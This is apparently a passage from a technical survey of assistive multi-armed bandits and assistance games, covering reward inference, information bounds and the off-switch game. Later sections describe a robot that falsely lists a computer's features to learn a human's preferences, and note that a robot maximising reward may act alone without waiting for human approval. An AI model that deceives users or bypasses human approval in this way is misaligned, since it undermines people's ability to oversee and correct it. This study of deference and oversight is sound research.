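In the other arrangement, the robot starts each round by either executing an option itself or letting the human choose. It learns what she would choose only by giving up control for that round. The trained robots mostly began by executing all the options about equally often, which gave the human a good estimate of each. They then let her choose for a while, and finally executed whichever option seemed best. This favours a human who picks the option with the highest average reward so far, because each choice reflects many rewards, while a win-stay-lose-shift choice reflects only the latest one. The robot still reduced the regret of the win-stay-lose-shift human in both arrangements, but in this one, reporting every reward was no longer clearly a good strategy for her.

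### People who do not report their rewards

A robot can sometimes help a human who uses no code. Chan and colleagues prove this for a human who suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other. The robot tries every option occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise executes the one she has suggested most. These trials correct her estimates even of options she would have given up on, and the average regret per round approaches zero.

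Learning without reports can be slow, though. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, study a recommender system, such as a video app, whose user is still finding out what she likes. She accepts each recommendation unless it looks clearly worse than another option, given her experience so far. The system sees whether she accepts, but not how much she enjoys the item. To identify her best option with an error probability of at most δ, the system needs a number of recommendations proportional to 1/δ in the standard case. If it saw her rewards, the number would grow only with log(1/δ). Reducing the error probability from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent multiplies 1/δ by 100 but log(1/δ) only by 3.

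The system spends most of this extra time waiting for the user to learn. Her early rejections may be based on a few unlucky experiences, and the system cannot tell whether they are. In the algorithm of Yao and colleagues, if the allowed risk of error is 5 per cent, a typical user with ten options has to accept 400 recommendations before the system relies on her rejections. At 0.5 per cent, she has to accept 4,000. Each acceptance or rejection gives the system one bit, as much as win-stay-lose-shift uses. If rewards were 0 or 1, she could use that bit to report her last reward, and the number of recommendations needed would grow only with log(1/δ). But her answers also determine which items she gets, so she would sometimes have to accept an item she expected to dislike, or reject a good one, to report that reward correctly. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022)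 extends the approach to users who choose between two recommended items and learn about each item from experience with similar ones.

Other researchers leave out the assistance and ask how much an observer can infer from a learner's choices. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) studies how to estimate each option's average reward from those choices. A good learner soon stops trying poor options, so the observer gets little evidence about them. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) describes a lower bound on the error that shrinks only with the square root of the number of times the learner tries an option. For a typical good learner, going from a thousand rounds to a million lowers this bound by less than a third.

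Petriconi and colleagues instead try to infer the learner's current beliefs about the differences between options. They consider a learner that chooses at random, with probabilities that depend in a known way on its estimates, and an observer who can estimate those probabilities. The method works while the learner is still exploring. In one version, if the learner chooses an option half the time, an error of half a percentage point in that probability shifts the inferred belief by about 0.013 of the learner's uncertainty. If the learner chooses it 99 per cent of the time, the same error can shift the belief by 0.25 of that uncertainty.

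The observer can learn the best option under weaker assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the learner's average regret falls to zero. An observer who always copies the learner's previous choice then has almost the same regret as the learner. But as with optimal demonstrations, the observer may not learn the rest of the reward function. To recover it, the paper needs a learner who keeps making mistakes, with probabilities that converge to those of a noisily rational agent. It leaves open how much an observer could gain by acting through the learner, as the robot does in the assistive bandit.

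Even a robot that sees part of the reward may gain little. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) let the robot see which kind of outcome occurred but not how much it was worth to the human. Their simulated human avoids risk more than is good for her, and the robot knows the form of this bias and tries to correct it. When the riskier of two options was better, the robot raised the average total reward from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.058). When the safer option was better, her caution was useful, and the robot lowered the average total from 161.4 to 159.2.

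Most experiments with people have reversed the roles. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018), 52 people chose among six slot machines for 30 rounds while a program that saw the rewards made suggestions. People switched to the program's suggestion only about 4 per cent of the time, or roughly once per game, but the suggestions affected their later choices. When two programs played alone, their regret differed by only 1 point, but people who played with the better one averaged 6 points less regret. Some people explored widely at first and then explored less, while others kept exploring at the same rate throughout. A robot that has to infer rewards from people's suggestions would need to know which kind of learner it was working with.

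## Checking whether the robot has been told enough

A human who follows win-stay-lose-shift shows the robot every reward she receives, but most people reveal less. *The assistive multi-armed bandit* gives a way to judge whether they reveal enough. It sets a minimum on the mutual information between the human's actions and the best option, which is the number of bits the robot can learn from her actions about which option is best.

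### The minimum in bits

Suppose that each of N options is equally likely to be the best at the start, and that the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most f. Chan and colleagues prove that the human's actions must then carry at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits about the best option. With four options and one wrong choice allowed in ten, the minimum is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 bits. With two options the formula gives −f, which is never above zero, so it demands nothing of the human.

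The result comes from Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how well anyone can guess from partial information. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) states the same simple form the other way round, as a minimum error for a given amount of information. This form is loose because it allows a whole bit for the question of whether the guess is wrong. The version proved in *Quantum information theory* keeps the exact amount, which is h(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f). If the guess is wrong, the robot also doesn't know which of the other N − 1 options is best, and this adds at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The human's actions must supply everything else:

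information ≥ log₂ N − h(f) − f log₂(N − 1).

For f = 0.1, h(f) is about 0.47, and the two forms give these minimums:

| Options | Simple form | Fuller form |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.53 bits |
| 4 | 0.80 bits | 1.37 bits |
| 16 | 2.60 bits | 3.14 bits |
| 1,024 | 8.00 bits | 8.53 bits |

The difference is always a little over half a bit, so it matters most when there are few options. Both columns assume that the robot starts out considering every option equally likely. A robot that was already 90 per cent sure of one option could pick it and meet the target without learning anything from the human.

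Reaching the minimum is necessary to meet the target but does not guarantee it. Suppose a human suggests the best of four options 90 per cent of the time and otherwise suggests one of the other three at random. Each suggestion carries exactly the minimum, 1.37 bits, and a robot that copies it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Another human names the best option 69 per cent of the time and otherwise says she doesn't know. She also supplies about 1.37 bits, but the robot has to guess whenever she doesn't know, so it is wrong 24 per cent of the time. The robot must also understand the human's rule for choosing suggestions. If she always suggests the worse of two options, she supplies the full bit, but a robot that copies her is always wrong.

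Chan and colleagues show that the same minimum applies to the information her actions carry about the rewards she has seen, since those rewards are her only evidence. Even a complete report of them can do little to help the robot choose an option. In the game with four options and uniform starting beliefs, a first success with A raises the probability that A is best from 0.25 to 0.40, and a failure lowers it to 0.10. Reporting that first reward takes one bit but gives the robot only 0.09 bits of information about which option is best. Petriconi and colleagues add that an observer with no other information can infer only a learner's current beliefs about the rewards from her actions, and those beliefs may be wrong.

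The pair therefore has to try the options as well as communicate. For regret to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the chance of a wrong choice in round t must shrink roughly like 1/t. As it shrinks, the fuller minimum rises towards log₂ N, which is two bits for four options. No human rule can supply this much information unless the pair tries every option often enough, so Chan and colleagues conclude that a robot that always executes its current best guess cannot achieve logarithmic regret.

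### Which learners are easier to help

Chan and colleagues tested the link between information and regret in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. For a range of learning rules, they measured how much the human's first five actions revealed about the best option and how much regret remained when a trained robot assisted her. Revealing more information was associated with lower regret (r = −0.82, p < 0.001).

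The rules included several versions of two common learners. One picks the option with the best record so far but sometimes chooses at random. The other uses Thompson sampling, which means she draws a plausible success rate for each option from her current beliefs and picks the option with the highest. Averaging several draws for each option makes her less random. The more deterministic versions of both learners were easier to help. When a human always suggests her current favourite among four options, a suggestion can carry up to 2 bits about which one it is, but at most 1.50 bits if she picks at random one time in ten.

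A deterministic learner can still explore. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* provides estimators for learners that add an uncertainty bonus to each option's average and pick the option with the highest total, so their exploration is predictable. The correlation Chan and colleagues found also comes entirely from simulated learners, so it does not establish how much real people's early choices reveal.

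### When copying the human goes wrong

If the human already knows which option is best and makes only random mistakes, the robot can simply execute the option she has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. Let fₖ be the probability that she suggests option k, and f* the probability that she suggests the best one. The limit is the sum, over all the other options, of

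(μ* − μₖ) / (√f* − √fₖ)².

If four options succeed with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and a human suggests the best one 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time, the limit on regret is about 35. Regret has no such limit for someone who is still learning, because even the best bandit policies keep adding a little regret as they explore.

The same robot can fail permanently with a greedy learner, who always suggests the option with the highest expected reward so far. Chan and colleagues prove this for a game with one familiar option and one unfamiliar one. Suppose the familiar option succeeds 45 per cent of the time, which the human knows, and the unfamiliar one 80 per cent, which she does not know. She starts with an expected reward of 0.5 for the unfamiliar option, so she suggests it. It fails one time in five. When it fails, her estimate drops to 1/3,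 and she suggests the familiar option in round 2. If the robot settles ties in favour of her latest suggestion, it executes the familiar option from then on. She learns nothing more about the unfamiliar option, and the pair loses 0.35 per round on average.

The robot from the previous section that also tries every option now and then fixes this problem. Suppose it overrides the human in round 10 and the unfamiliar option succeeds. Her estimate for that option rises to 0.5, and she suggests it again from round 11. By round 18 she has suggested the two options equally often, and the robot switches to the better one.

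If the human most often suggests the option with the best record, this robot is sure to settle on the best option eventually, but there is no guaranteed deadline. If the robot overrides her only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the first of these trials also fails, her estimate for the better option falls to 1/4. She then needs to see it succeed twice before she suggests it again, which can't happen before round 1,000.

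### The cost of assuming that she already knows

If a robot assumes that a person knows what she likes when she is still learning, it will mistake her experiments for preferences. Suppose it assumes that she picks the best of four options nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the four at random. After her first suggestion, it will be 92.5 per cent sure that she has named the best option. But she has not yet received any reward, so the probability should still be 25 per cent.

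Chan and colleagues measured the damage after five actions using the log probability density that the robot's belief assigned to the true success rates. The uniform prior scores 0, so a negative score means the robot would have done better to ignore the human.

| Human's learning rule | Robot knows the rule | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
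| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

The upper-credible-limit rule favours options that might turn out to be very good and adds noise to the choice. Researchers use it to model how people behave in bandit games. For three of the five rules, the wrong assumption made the robot's estimate worse than its prior. (Only two are named in the paper's text, but its table shows the same result for the third, the upper credible limit.) With Thompson sampling and the upper credible limit, even a robot that knew the rule had learned almost nothing after five actions.

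### Wrong models that still help

If a designer doesn't know how people learn, some wrong assumptions are much safer than others. Chan and colleagues trained each robot for one kind of human, then paired it with the other kinds. The table shows the change in total reward over 50 rounds compared with the human playing alone, with the correct assumption in bold. The bottom row is a simple average of the five learners and does not appear in the paper.

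| Actual human | Robot assumes: mostly greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Already knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | **2.13** | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.94 | **3.75** | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | **0.60** | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | **2.43** | 0.74 | 1.28 |
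| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | **−0.71** | −1.50 |
| Already knows | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | **1.46** |
| Average of the five learners | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.19 | −0.02 | −0.76 | −1.27 |

The robot trained for a mostly greedy human is the safest choice here. It helped everyone except the Gittins learner, who already plays so well that no robot helped her. The mostly greedy human is the hardest to help with a wrong model, since only the robot trained for her raised her reward.

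A robot that assumes the human already knows what she likes does worst on average, although it helps the upper-credible-limit learner. Chan and colleagues write that assuming the Gittins policy hurts performance across the board, but this learner gained 0.74 from that assumption. Four of the five wrong assumptions helped her, which is encouraging if people learn this way. A designer would still need to watch people learn before relying on this result, because a mostly greedy person would lose reward with all but one of these robots.

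### Facts that only one player can see

The human and the robot may also each have information about the world that the other lacks. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives each player a separate observation after every step. The imaginary coordinator of the original game was useful because θ was the only private information. When both players have private observations, finding an optimal pair of policies is much harder in the worst case. If they can share everything they see, the problem again becomes one for a single decision-maker.

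Emmons and colleagues illustrate what silence costs with a choice among five products. Each product has one score that only the human can see and another that only the robot may see, both drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Its value is the sum of the two. The robot cannot speak but can hide products, after which the human picks from those still visible. Suppose that the robot sees all five of its own scores and hides the products with the lowest ones, and that she always picks the visible product with her highest score. The average value is then easy to calculate:

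| What the robot does | Average value of the chosen product |
|---|---|
| hides nothing | 1.33 |
| hides one product | 1.38 |
| hides two or three | 1.42 |
| hides four | 1.33 |
| learns the human's scores and leaves only the best product | 1.48 |

By hiding products, the robot gives the human some information about its scores, but it also removes options that she may have good reason to prefer. Hiding products recovers about 58 per cent of what the pair would gain from full communication. In the simulations of Emmons and colleagues, where the human's choices were noisy, when the robot had no private information, hiding products only reduced the reward. Hiding became more useful as the robot saw more scores. When the human chose almost at random, the robot did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her.

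Emmons and colleagues call an action observation interference if it gives the human less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. They prove that in some games, every optimal pair of policies includes such actions. But if the robot can send the human unlimited messages, there is always an optimal pair that avoids interference. This second result assumes that messages take no effort and that both players understand them, and they expect both assumptions to sometimes fail in practice.

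In a second example, the human chooses one of two computers for a job, and the robot will later choose one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics processors and only a little about the brand of its main processor. If neither of today's computers has graphics processors, the robot learns from her choice which brand she likes but nothing about whether she wants graphics processors. The robot could find out by falsely listing one of the computers as having them.

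The human could prevent this by using her choice as a code, with the first computer meaning "graphics" and the second "no graphics". Suppose the right brand is worth 0.1 and the right type of computer is worth 1. The code gives her the wrong brand half the time, an average loss of 0.05, but it raises the expected reward from the robot's later choice from 0.5 to 1. Emmons and colleagues doubt that people would use such a code without prior agreement. They prove that in some games every optimal pair needs either a human who gives up immediate reward to signal or a robot that interferes. If both players can send messages, at least one optimal pair needs neither.

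More information does not always help a human who makes mistakes. In the paper's third example, one of two settings for a command is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better setting, and the full manual also gives its value. With β = 1, she earns 3.93 on average after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual. After reading the manual, she is less careful when the better setting is worth only 1, and she loses more from this than she gains from being more careful when it is worth 7.

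### More communication and who makes the decision

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) ask whether communication also makes the robot more willing to leave decisions to the human. The robot can take its one possible action, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve or stop the action. In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows, so the robot can always wait without losing reward.

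In their main example, the robot has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the robot knows which of the two the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code earns:

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the human does best to approve only on the new system, and the pair earns 1 on average. They earn 1.75 if the robot runs code for the old system without asking and waits only when the code is for the new one. So always leaving the decision to her is not optimal, even though she is perfectly rational.

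A single bit from either player raises the average to 2, the most they can earn. If the human tells the robot which system she has, the robot can decide alone without waiting. If the robot tells her which code it has, it can always wait and let her decide. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds whenever one player can pass on everything it observes. They also prove that a larger set of possible messages never lowers the reward of an optimal pair, because the players can ignore the extra messages.

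Partial communication can change deference in either direction. In another of their games, the human sees a number from 1 to 4 and the robot sees one of five letters, with all 20 combinations equally likely. The action earns a reward only in the combinations below and loses 30 in all the others:

| Letter the robot sees | Human's numbers for which the action pays | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 3 | 10 |
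| A | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| B | only 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 1 |
| D | only 3 | 1 |

Without messages, the robot waits only when it sees X, and the human approves if her number is 1 or 3. They earn 1 on average, and the robot waits in 20 per cent of cases. If she can say whether her number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), the average rises to 1.3 and the robot waits in 40 per cent of cases. For example, once the robot knows her number is low, it can wait when it sees B, because she will approve if her number is 1 and stop it if her number is 2.

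Garber and colleagues also claim that letting the robot send more messages can make it wait less. In their example as printed, a robot that always waits can earn just as much as one that sometimes acts alone. Raising one of the payoffs slightly breaks this tie and makes the claim true. The robot then uses its one bit to tell the human which of two rare cases it has seen, and acts alone in the common case.

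A designer may want the robot to defer to the human even when it would earn more reward by waiting less. Garber and colleagues point out that the reward in the model may not capture everything the human wants, so a robot that maximises that reward by acting without asking may do things she would have stopped.

The guarantee that more information never hurts also assumes that the human draws conclusions from the robot's decision to wait. Garber and colleagues study a human who ignores that decision and approves whenever the action looks good on average. As long as the robot knows how she decides, giving it more information still never lowers the reward, but giving her more information can. In one of their examples, the pair earns 1/2 on average when she has only a rough idea of the situation, because she approves in doubtful cases and the robot switches itself off in the bad ones. When she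 sees the situation in more detail, she refuses the doubtful cases, and the average falls to 1/3.
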